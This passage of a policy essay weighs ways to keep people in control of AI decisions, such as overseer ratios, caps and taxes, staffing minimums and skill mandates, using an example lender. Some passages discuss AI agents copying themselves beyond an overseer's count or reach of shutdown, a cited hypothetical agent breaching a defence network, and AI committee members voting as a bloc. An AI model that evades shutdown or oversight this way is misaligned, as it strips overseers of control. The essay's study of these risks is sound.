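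The model also has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. The committee could reach this state sooner than the table suggests, because if its three AI members were copies of one AI model and always voted alike, they would win every vote regardless of how the two humans voted.

If all five committee members are human, the coalition method and a cap give opposite results for the example lender. Under a cap, the bank counts as heavily automated because software decides 90% of applications. But people set the rule behind those 900,000 decisions and can change it next month, so the coalition method counts the bank as under human control. Someone worried that people will lose their influence over institutions should probably care more about the committee, though having humans on it doesn't help an applicant who wants a person to look at her circumstances.

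The coalition method is easy to check where a body has written voting rules, but much of a company's business runs on hierarchy and habit. The method can also miss influence that comes before the vote. If software prepares three possible scores and the committee chooses among them, the table still lists ten groups of three humans and leaves out the software's influence. Moon and Boudreaux identify such influence as one of three ways AI erodes human agency, along with removing humans from decision-making roles and giving AI systems such roles.

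In the 2026 RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux suggests also tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. A low override rate is as ambiguous as a high rate of agreement, but a sudden fall in the override rate would give an inspector a reason to test the officers.

### A cap or a tax

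A government that could measure the share of decisions made by AI might tax those decisions instead of capping them. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares taxes and caps. If a regulator knew every firm's costs, the two could produce the same result. Otherwise, a cap fixes the quantity but leaves the cost uncertain, while a tax fixes the price but leaves the quantity uncertain. The better choice depends on whether an unexpected cost or an unexpected quantity would do more harm.

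The layoff model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrates the case for a tax. In the version with ten firms and a friction of one wage, each automated task costs the firms 35% of a wage in lost demand, but the firm that automates bears 3.5% of a wage. A tax of 31.5% of a wage on each automated task makes up the difference. Suppose the government expects AI to cost 30% of a wage and sets either this tax or a 35% cap on the share of tasks automated, but the actual cost differs.

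| Actual cost of AI, as a share of a wage | Best automated share for the firms together | Share under the cap | Share under the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 35% | 15% |
| 30% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 10% | 55% | 35% | 55% |
| Almost nothing | 65% | 35% | 65% |

The tax gives the best result in every row because each automated task does the same harm, however many tasks are automated. The cap is too loose when AI is expensive and too strict when AI is cheap.

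The answer changes if harm grows faster as automation spreads. Let k be the rate at which a firm's gain from each further task falls, h the rate at which the harm from each further task rises, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about the firms' savings. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a tax over a cap becomes

σ²(k − h) / 2k².

The cap is better than the tax only if h is larger than k. In the table h is zero. But Moon and Boudreaux cite theories in which, once automation passes a certain point, people lose the skills, institutions and standing they would need to take decisions back. Near such a point, h would be very large. If the point were 60%, the tax in the last row would let firms go past it, and it might then be too late to raise the tax.

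A government could both tax each AI decision and cap the share of decisions made by AI at, say, 50%, to keep firms below the level where delegation becomes dangerous. But nobody knows what that level is, or whether it exists. A cap set too high gives no protection, and one set too low needlessly slows decisions for loan applicants.

A tax on each AI decision has the practical advantage that it doesn't require a count of all decisions. At $1 a decision, the example lender would owe $900,000 a year, even if it also logged 800,000 choices of letter as human decisions. Under a tax on the AI's percentage share, logging those choices would reduce the bill by lowering the share from 90% to 50%.

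Neither version deals with rubber-stamping. If an officer costs a bank $50 an hour and approves a case every 1.2 seconds, the average pace of Cigna's doctors, each approval costs the bank less than two cents. If her approval makes an AI decision count as a human one, the bank can spend those two cents to avoid a $1 tax. The tax would raise money only if the law also defined how much a person must do for a decision to count as human.

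## Limiting the number of AI agents per human overseer

An overseer ratio is the number of AI systems or agents that one human may supervise at a time. If the example lender ran 400 lending agents and the law allowed ten per person, all 40 officers would have to be on duty whenever the agents were working. If the lender doubled its agents, it would have to double its overseers too.

Most of the evidence on how many AI agents one person can oversee comes from robots, drones and driverless cars. Engineers studied how many machines one person can run long before AI agents existed.

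### The formula for machines per person

Roboticists use the term "fan-out" for the number of identical robots that one person can control effectively. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003. It depends on two lengths of time, which Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, define. Neglect time (NT) is how long, on average, an operator can ignore a robot before its expected performance falls below a chosen threshold. Interaction time (IT) is how long she needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what it should do and give the instruction. Then

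fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

Suppose a robot can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. While it works alone, the operator has time to attend to six others, so she can run seven. If engineers improve the robots to work alone for 60 minutes, she can run 13.

A fixed ratio therefore becomes outdated as machines improve. If a law had set the limit at seven, a firm with 280 of these robots would need 40 overseers. After the improvement, 22 would be enough, and the firm would have a good argument for repealing the law. *Plan or not* (2014) measured a similar shift in an urban search-and-rescue task, where fan-out was 1.66 when the robot could not plan for itself and 2.30 when it could.

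Researchers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality system for supervising drones, found in pilot tests that each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds. Taking manual control of one, for example after it lost its GPS signal, took about 38 seconds. By the formula, one person could manage about seven drones if every interaction took that long. The researchers chose to test fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

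### Why the formula is too optimistic

An operator with seven of the robots in the first example would be busy for the whole of every 35-minute cycle. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. To stay within that limit, she could run only four of the robots, because a fifth would keep her busy 71% of the time. With the improved robots, she could run nine instead of 13.

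The formula also ignores waiting. If two robots need help at once, one has to wait, and a robot may wait even longer if the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If each robot in the first example waits five minutes for attention, the answer falls from seven to four. Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one person supervised four armed drones that mostly flew themselves. Including waiting times reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. Even in a highly automated system, where the operator stepped in only for exceptions, capacity fell by 36%. They regard the corrected figure as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person can control. The 2025 dissertation *A Predictive Model for Understanding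 and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* also finds the older models too optimistic, partly because "neglect time" mixes up what a robot can do with how a person behaves.

Problems are probably harder to notice in office software than in drones. A drone that loses its GPS signal can raise an alarm, but a lending agent that starts misreading payslips may keep issuing refusals that look normal. Nobody knows its neglect time until someone checks its work. The limit also depends on the error threshold. If the example lender tolerates an error rate of 2% instead of 1%, its agents can run alone for longer and the formula allows more of them per officer. A regulator using the formula would have to set the threshold and test the agents itself, because the bank saves money whenever the measured neglect time goes up.

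### Ratios for driverless cars and drones

In December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines that let fully driverless taxis operate in designated areas with at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. The guidelines include no calculation to support this ratio. In the basic formula, a fan-out of three means that each car can run alone for only twice as long as it needs help, such as ten minutes alone for every five minutes of help. If the cars need help less often than that, the ratio is either deliberately cautious or out of date.

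Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a person to supervise the vehicle remotely but does not limit how many vehicles one person may supervise. The supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes, among other things. The vehicle must also be able to bring itself to a safe state if it cannot continue. California's 2018 rules for testing cars without a driver likewise required manufacturers to monitor the cars and keep a communication link with them, without fixing a ratio of cars to people.

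A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed why an average can mislead. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis asked remote staff to confirm what to do at about the same time. Waymo said the backlog delayed some answers and contributed to congestion. The robots in the formula work on independent tasks, so they would rarely all need help at once. If all seven robots in the first example needed help at once, the last would wait 30 minutes.

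In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a rule for drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Certified companies would need an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and a flight coordinator, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*. The coordinator would oversee the aircraft directly and could monitor several at once, according to Pilot Institute's *Part 108 explained*.

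The number of drones per supervisor would depend on the system and the type of operation. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* interprets the FAA's draft rule as letting one supervisor oversee a whole fleet of highly automated drones in some situations, such as when the system has passed a validation check. In more restricted situations, one person could monitor only one drone at a time. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would evaluate plans to fly multiple drones case by case. Case-by-case review is slower than applying a single limit, but it could allow a higher limit for a better drone without a change in the law.

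The draft also limits how many drones a company may fly under a simple permit. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists a limit of 50 for demonstration flights, a limit of one for recreational flights and no limit for flight tests. These limits depend on the purpose of the flight, not on how many drones a person can watch, so a company could fly 50 demonstration drones with ten coordinators or with one. Larger fleets may need an operating certificate, which requires a more thorough FAA review.

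On 10 July 2026, the FAA sent the final Part 108 rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted that the rule's substance was not yet public. The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

### What counts as one agent

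Each car has a number plate and is in one place at a time, so an inspector can count the cars in a fleet and divide by the number of people on shift. Even with vehicles, this ratio means less if one person directs a group with a single command, since steering 100 simple robots with one instruction is much less work than managing 100 separate missions. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes early user studies in which the gains from adding robots levelled off at about eight per person, but it also reports some tasks with no plateau.

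Software makes counting much harder. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up her internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents and a cluster of small, cheap ones. Three months later the FBI arrives because some agent has connected her home to a defence contractor's network, and the small agents no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the original and its copies are one agent or 18. Kimi K2.5, a model they cite, can already direct up to 100 sub-agents. A loan officer with seven such agents might be supervising seven or as many as 707, depending on whether sub-agents count.

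Suppose an officer at the example lender gives one agent 18 loan applications, and the agent makes 17 copies of itself so that each can work on one application. Whether the officer is within the limit depends on what the rule counts.

| What the rule counts | Agents under this officer | How the bank could keep the number low |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that a person started | 1 | Let that agent start as many copies as it likes |
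| Agents running at the same moment | 18 | Have one fast agent work through the files in turn |
| Accounts with access to the bank's systems | 1 to 18 | Let the copies share a login |
| Different AI models | 1 | Use the same model for everything |

A broad definition of an AI agent doesn't solve this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) counts copies made by other agents as agents, along with systems of several agents acting together. This suits the paper's purpose, which is to make sure that some legal person answers for everything an agent does. But under this definition the officer would have at least 19 agents, the 18 individual ones and the group they form.

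Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of identity. "Thin" identity means connecting each action to a responsible human, and "thick" identity means separating AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals. They propose solving both with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp could act only with a digital certificate, so a court could trace each act to the owners.

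A-corps might work for liability, where a court mainly needs to know whom to sue. They would not help much with an overseer ratio, because one A-corp could contain a thousand agents, and the AI manager could give any of them permission to act. Counting A-corps would therefore not show how many agents there are. But the certificates would record each act, and acts are easier to count than agents.

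The EU's AI Act has a similar difficulty. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly assumes regulators can draw a boundary around a system when a company deploys it. An agent that starts new agents while it works does not stay inside such a boundary.

Even with an agreed way to count agents, a limit on their number would not account for changes in their speed. If a lending agent takes 30 minutes per application, an officer overseeing seven agents is responsible for 14 applications an hour. If a new version takes three minutes, the same officer with seven agents is responsible for 140. A city taxi cannot become ten times faster, so limiting the number of taxis per overseer also limits how much driving each person oversees.

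Firms can also put AI managers between the human and the other agents. An officer who supervises seven managers, each directing seven agents, could have an official ratio of seven while 49 agents handle the applications. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. A repeat with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO" went much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. This is one case, and the changes were made together, so the AI manager's effect can't be isolated. Still, it gives some reason to count the agents under the managers as well as the managers themselves.

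### Limiting the overseer's load

A rule could instead limit how much work reaches each overseer, measured in the overseer's time. It then wouldn't matter whether 14 cases came from one agent or 14.

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose a test of this kind for companies that use AI agents. They adapt a principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems, that a controller needs at least as many kinds of response as there are kinds of disturbance. Their test requires human capacity multiplied by the gain from tools to be at least as great as the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. For example, a tool that groups 500 identical alerts into one would multiply the number of alerts a person could handle.

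They present this as a condition that a company can test. The difficulty is measuring "variety", because an agent that can write its own programs has no fixed list of behaviours. Minutes are a cruder measure, but any queueing system can record them. If we borrow the 70% ceiling from the drone research, a load limit could be

cases per hour × minutes per case ≤ 42.

At five minutes a case, an officer who is busy no more than 70% of the time could review eight cases an hour. Seven agents that each completed two applications an hour would send her 14, so a ratio of seven would be too high if she had to review everything. The 70% figure comes from people who supervised vehicles in real time, and a regulator would have to test whether it also holds for people who read loan files.

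The main weakness of a load limit is that a bank can reduce its officers' load by letting agents decide more cases alone. With no other rule, a bank whose officers reviewed nothing would comply. The limit therefore needs a second rule specifying which cases a person must review. Suppose the law required officers to review all 200,000 of the example lender's automatic refusals, with each officer reviewing no more than eight an hour. The work would take 25,000 hours and require about 16 officers. If the number of refusals rose tenfold, the bank would need 157 officers or would have to slow its agents down. The number of officers required would then grow with the amount of work agents do, which a limit on the number of agents per officer cannot guarantee.

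The rule would also need a minimum review time or seeded-error tests, because officers could otherwise keep their recorded load light by rubber-stamping.

Telukunta and colleagues are right to apply their test to the peak. Eight cases spread over an hour are manageable, but if all eight arrive at once, the last waits 35 minutes. Bunching is likely at the example lender if all its agents use the same AI model, because one fault can then affect every agent. A rule could make agents pause whenever the queue would take the officers more than, say, an hour to clear, but applicants would have to wait while the agents are idle.

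Under the framework, a company should also raise or lower an agent's autonomy according to the quality of the agent's decisions. The example lender might let its agents approve loans of up to $5,000 alone, then lower the limit to $1,000 after a month with too many mistakes. But the lower limit would send more cases to the officers just when they had the most mistakes to correct, so it would work only if they had time to spare.

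Cummings and Mitchell note that operators can lose track of a situation through boredom as well as overload. An officer who receives one alert a day may be poorly prepared to handle it, so a regulator might want to set both a minimum and a maximum workload.

### What the overseer must still be able to do

Even with spare time, an overseer needs to be able to find out what the agents are doing and stop them. Germany lists what the human supervisor of a driverless car must be able to do, and this approach transfers quite well to software. The officer at the example lender would need to be able to see which agents are running and what each one may do, and to withdraw those permissions.

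An agent is harder to stop once it has copied itself. If the officer shuts down the agent she started, its 17 copies may keep running, so the shutdown command has to reach everything the agent created. The bank also needs records that remain after the agents are gone, since the householder in *How to Count AIs* could not question the ones that had vanished.

Some tools can stop an agent without waiting for a person to notice a problem. Blycha and colleagues mention an Nvidia platform that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can quarantine, from separate hardware, any agent that tries to leave. This could reduce the overseer's load, but it would not stop an agent that wrongly refuses applicants while staying inside its environment.

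An overseer cannot stop agents that belong to someone else. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which agents from several organisations interact. If a customer's agent negotiates a loan with the bank's agent, the bank's officer can stop only the bank's agent. That ends the exchange, but it does not undo what the customer's agent has already done with the bank's offer, such as showing it to a rival lender.

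A regulator could test the officer's power to stop her agents by running an unannounced drill. An inspector would ask her to stop everything working under her, then count how many agents were still running a minute later. The result would not depend on whether the bank's lawyers regarded the 18 copies as one agent.

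## Requiring a minimum number of human staff

A minimum staffing rule requires a set number of qualified people to be present or employed, whatever the machines can do. It is easier to enforce than an overseer ratio because an inspector only has to compare a crew list with the people on board, or a payroll with the people at their desks, without counting agents, reading software logs or working out which decisions AI made. The law also doesn't need to define AI.

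The rule must also specify who counts as qualified, where they must be and what happens when someone is missing. In the strictest version, the machine may not run without the required staff, so a train short of crew stays in the station. In a looser version, the organisation only has to employ enough people.

### Two people on a train

The typical crew of a US train shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), an Eleventh Circuit judgment on the current rule. The engineer drives, and the conductor manages the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical problems. In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration's regulation *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) made two people the legal minimum on most trains. Both must travel with the train and be able to communicate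 directly with each other.

The regulation has exceptions. Smaller railroads may continue one-person operations that they had already run for two years, and may start new ones without hazardous materials if they notify the agency and adopt certain safety measures. The largest railroads need the agency's approval to use one-person crews, and so do smaller railroads that want to start carrying hazardous materials with one person. They must submit a risk assessment, and the agency approves the plan if it would be "as safe or safer than" using two people. A railroad with good enough technology could therefore qualify for a smaller crew, which makes the rule weaker than a true minimum.

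Regulators became concerned about crew size in July 2013, when an oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and the explosions killed 47 people. Months later, an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, and its crew of several people helped keep the fire from getting out of control. Neither accident clearly shows the effect of crew size. The Lac-Mégantic train had been left unattended with too few hand brakes applied, and Canada's Transportation Safety Board could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the disaster.

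The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a rule on train crew size in 2016, then dropped it in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. An appeals court overturned that withdrawal in 2021, partly because the agency had ignored commenters' safety concerns. The FRA's next proposal received about 13,500 comments, and more than 98.5% supported a two-person rule. A former engineer described a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or bell. His conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and waved the child away. Other commenters pointed out that a second crew member can help open a road crossing when a stopped train is blocking an ambulance.

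The FRA also cited research on the mental demands of running a train, and listed eight safety functions of a conductor that the railroads' automatic braking system, Positive Train Control, does not perform. Its accident statistics were weaker evidence. Accidents caused by human error rose from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. But Vantuono points out in *FRA Crew Size Rule* that labour agreements already kept the largest railroads from using one-person crews, so many of those accidents probably happened to crews of two. The trend may justify caution about change in general, but it does not show that smaller crews do worse. The agency admitted that it lacked the data to put a money value on the rule's benefits.

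Better data would be slow to collect. If one-person crews had 20% more accidents of this kind, or 1.61 per million miles instead of 1.34, researchers would need about 320 million train miles with each type of crew to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A railroad that ran five million miles a year with one-person crews would take 64 years to cover that distance. Disasters like Lac-Mégantic are much rarer, and a rule that keeps two people on most trains also prevents researchers from collecting most of the evidence.

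Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the regulation, but the Eleventh Circuit rejected their case 2–1 on 11 August 2026. The majority held that an agency may act on research and testimony without "gold-standard quantitative data", and that demanding statistical certainty would mean waiting for trains to crash. The dissenting judge thought that the evidence did not justify a minimum and that the agency should have counted the wages of the extra crew members, according to Reuters' *Les compagnies ferroviaires américaines de fret voient leur recours rejeté*. In September, Curley (2026) reported in *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule* that industry groups had asked the full court to rehear the case.

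### Two pilots in the cockpit

EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Long-haul flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. Manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so that airlines would need fewer pilots on those flights. A later step could be to have a single pilot for the whole flight.

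The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. They found that the second pilot does several jobs that no available system could do as well.

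One job of a second pilot is to notice when the other is ill. In a 1971 experiment, when one pilot pretended to be subtly incapacitated, the other took 90 seconds on average to notice. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a human co-pilot at this. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they would usually notice later than a co-pilot would, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

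A second pilot also catches mistakes. In one simulated failure, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected this only after the other pilot returned. A sleeping pilot is also slow to help. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet would leave a sleeping pilot 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask. The other pilot would be alone for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between toilet breaks.

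The study concluded that an equal level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying that flying with one pilot at the controls is more dangerous. The simulator tests found no effect of grogginess on how crews performed after an interrupted rest, although few pilots took part. Manufacturers had not shared details of all the systems they were planning. Pilots already fly alone for short periods, since current rules let one of them nap for up to 45 minutes.

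EASA paused its work on the proposal in June 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that before reconsidering, the agency wants cockpits that can, among other things, manage a lone pilot's workload and monitor the pilot's health. The agency's conclusion applies to current cockpits, so it could change with better technology.

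When there is little evidence, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. EASA kept the second pilot because nobody had shown that flying with one pilot was as safe, while the FRA declined in 2019 to require a second train crew member because nobody had shown that one-person crews were less safe. The evidence on AI will probably be limited too, so anyone drafting a minimum staffing rule for it should state which side must provide the proof.

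### Crews for ships that can sail without them

Merchant ships on international voyages generally carry a safe-manning certificate, in which the country where the ship is registered sets its minimum crew by number and rank. Officials consider the ship's size, type and degree of automation, so they can approve a smaller crew for a more automated ship. Owners can also register their ships elsewhere, so a country that requires larger crews may lose ships to countries that allow smaller ones.

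In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships. The code has applied to cargo ships as a voluntary standard since 1 July 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), and the IMO plans to bring a binding version into force in 2032. The code takes a goal-based approach, requiring autonomous ships to be as safe as people expect conventional ones to be. Draft chapters listed in Baird Maritime's *IMO finalises new safety code for autonomous ships* cover manning and watchkeeping, but the framework includes ships with nobody on board.

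The code does require a master, or captain, who keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from the shore (MarineLink, *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*). An earlier IMO review had found the master's legal role in autonomous operations unclear (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*).

A master ashore may have full authority over a ship but cannot put out a fire in its engine room. If a cargo ship has no crew, though, a fire aboard cannot kill any sailors. That is a reasonable argument for allowing smaller crews at sea, but it doesn't apply to a passenger aircraft or to a train that carries oil through a town.

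### Nurses per patient

Hospitals offer better evidence on minimum staffing than trains or ships, because they treat many patients and record who dies. A 1999 California law led to the first statewide nurse-to-patient ratios in the United States, which took effect in 2004. A nurse in intensive care may have at most two patients, and a nurse on a general medical or surgical ward at most five (six in the first year). The limits apply at all times, including while nurses take breaks.

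California's nurse staffing law increased staffing, but researchers disagree about whether patients benefited. Aiken, Sloane and colleagues surveyed more than 22,000 nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania for *Implications of the California nurse staffing mandate for other states* (2010). They estimated that if surgical wards in the other two states had matched California's staffing, New Jersey would have had 13.9% fewer surgical deaths and Pennsylvania 10.6% fewer. However, they compared different hospitals at about the same time, and well-staffed hospitals may also be better in other ways.

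*The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2012) followed California's hospitals before and after the state set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios. Hospitals that had to hire the most nurses did not improve more than the others on the study's measures of patient safety. *California's minimum nurse staffing legislation* (Mark, Harless and colleagues, 2013) compared California with other states over time and found that, in some California hospitals, fewer patients died from treatable complications but infections from medical care rose. Before-and-after comparisons like these are usually more reliable for judging a law, so the evidence that the California ratios saved lives is weaker than the study described earlier suggests.

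Even if minimum nurse staffing clearly worked, the result would not transfer easily to AI. An extra nurse checks on patients and gives them medicine, but an extra loan officer helps applicants only if the bank lets her look at their files. The nursing studies also compare more nurses with fewer, whereas the question about AI is how people compare with software that can do much of the same work. And if a staffing rule is meant to preserve people's influence over institutions, figures on deaths and infections cannot show whether it works.

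The California law has one feature worth copying. The required staff grows with the number of patients, so a hospital that admits twice as many surgical patients needs about twice as many nurses on its wards.

### Presence without authority

The main objection to minimum staffing rules is that a person can be present without having any authority, or anything to do. Steam locomotives needed a fireman to tend the boiler, and US railroads went on carrying firemen for decades on diesel locomotives, which didn't need them. Union agreements and some state laws required this until an arbitration award in 1963 let the railroads phase out most of those jobs in freight service. An inspector who only counted the crew would have found these trains fully staffed, even though the firemen had no boiler to tend.

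Critics see similar motives in today's rules. Unions fought for the two-person train crew, and AVweb reports that pilots' unions welcomed EASA's pause out of concern for job security as well as safety. But people who want to keep their jobs can still be right about safety, and the conductor who saved the child was useful whatever his union's motives were. A better test of a staffing rule is whether the second person had the power to do something in past emergencies that a machine or a distant colleague could not have done, and did it.

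By that test, some arguments for a second crew member are weaker than others. The Federal Railroad Administration's (FRA) main example of an accident that is more likely with a one-person crew is an engineer collapsing at the controls. An alerter, which stops the train when the engineer does not respond, deals with that and costs much less than a conductor. But an alerter cannot set hand brakes on the cars or tell firefighters what the train is carrying. The FRA accepts that a second crew member may also fail to apply enough hand brakes, but argues that an engineer working alone may have no way to secure the train until help arrives.

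Staffing rules also raise costs. Some railroads said a two-person rule would push freight onto trucks, which may be less safe. The agency replied in *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)* that costs would be lower than the railroads had projected and that it expected no such shift. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Full Crew Railroad Regulation* argues that the rule will discourage railroads from introducing technology that would improve safety, because they would have to pay for the second person anyway. That seems plausible for technology whose main benefit is saving wages, although the "as safe or safer" exception gives railroads some reason to develop it.

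Supporters can reply that a national rule imposes the cost on every railroad, so none loses business to a rival with smaller crews. The same reasoning would apply to banks only if the rule also covered online lenders and other competitors. Otherwise lending would move to firms without a staffing requirement.

### A minimum of 40 loan officers

Suppose a law required the example lender to employ at least 40 loan officers. The table shows that this would do little to restrict delegation as the number of applications grew, compared with a rule that, like California's nurse ratios, requires more staff when there is more work. It assumes that officers spend 38 minutes on each case they decide.

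| Applications a year | Share that 40 officers could decide | Officers needed at one per 25,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 40 |
| 10,000,000 | 1% | 400 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.1% | 4,000 |

With a fixed minimum, the bank could delegate 99.9% of its decisions and still comply. Unless the law specified the officers' duties, the bank could delegate every decision and assign them other work, such as selling insurance. The minimum would also burden the wrong lenders. If 40 officers cost $3.2 million a year, a bank with a million applications would pay $3.20 for each, but a small lender with 20,000 would pay $160. The rule would barely affect the most automated banks but might force small ones to close.

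Requiring one officer per 25,000 applications would limit the bank's growth, since it would have to hire 360 people before it could handle ten times as many applications. But the requirement would not ensure that any officer opened a file. For that, the law would also have to include a sign-off rule or reserve some decisions for officers.

Another option is to require people to be on duty whenever the software is working, as on a train. The lender's software runs around the clock, or 8,760 hours a year, so keeping seven officers on duty would take 61,320 hours, almost all the time that the 40 officers have. Each of the seven would be responsible for about 16 decisions an hour. If volume grew tenfold, each would be responsible for 163, far too many to review, but the officers could still watch for a sudden jump in refusals and switch the software off. They would need explicit authority to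 do that, and the lender should test whether they use it. If two of them fell ill one night, the software would have to stop and applicants would have to wait until replacements arrived.

This version also gives the officers more leverage, because a strike would stop the software. If the law only required the bank to employ 40 officers, the software would keep lending during a strike.

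## Requiring people to keep the skill to decide without AI

A proficiency mandate requires people to keep, and show, the skill to do a task without AI. If the example lender had to switch off its software, it would need officers who could judge an application without a score. A law that keeps 40 officers on the payroll does not guarantee this, because an officer can spend years confirming what the software proposes. The bank can still delegate decisions under a proficiency mandate, but delegation stays reversible because people still know how to make those decisions themselves.

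Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people with the necessary expertise. A bank has little commercial reason to keep these people, because it earns nothing from expertise it hopes not to use.

### Why unused skills fade

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained the problem using industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because they think human operators are unreliable. They then leave operators the tasks they could not automate, which often include taking over when something goes wrong.

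An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After years of only watching the controls, an operator may control the process no better than a beginner. She then has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and she needs more skill than usual.

Bainbridge thought that knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also build this knowledge only by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A loan officer who learns on Thursday that the software has been misreading payslips since Monday has no such feel for the week's cases.

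The first automated plants could rely on people who had learned to run them by hand, but later operators would not have that experience. If a tenth of the example lender's officers left every year, about 14 of the original 40 would remain after ten years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator.

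### Pilots

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall. The captain was resting, and one of the two co-pilots at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

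French investigators concluded in 2012 that the crew of Air France Flight 447 never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable speed readings at high altitude, so the accident is better evidence about skills pilots never learned than about skills they lost. The investigators recommended regular exercises in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude.

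In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested which flying skills pilots keep after years of automation. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers counted the tasks on which pilots made at least one significant error in speed, altitude or course. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, *Use It or Lose It*, 2015). Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

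The study was small and tested the pilots only after they had come to rely on automation, so it cannot show how skilled they were before. If the pattern holds more widely, though, office workers such as loan officers could lose much of their skill, because a loan officer's skill is almost entirely of the kind that seems to fade.

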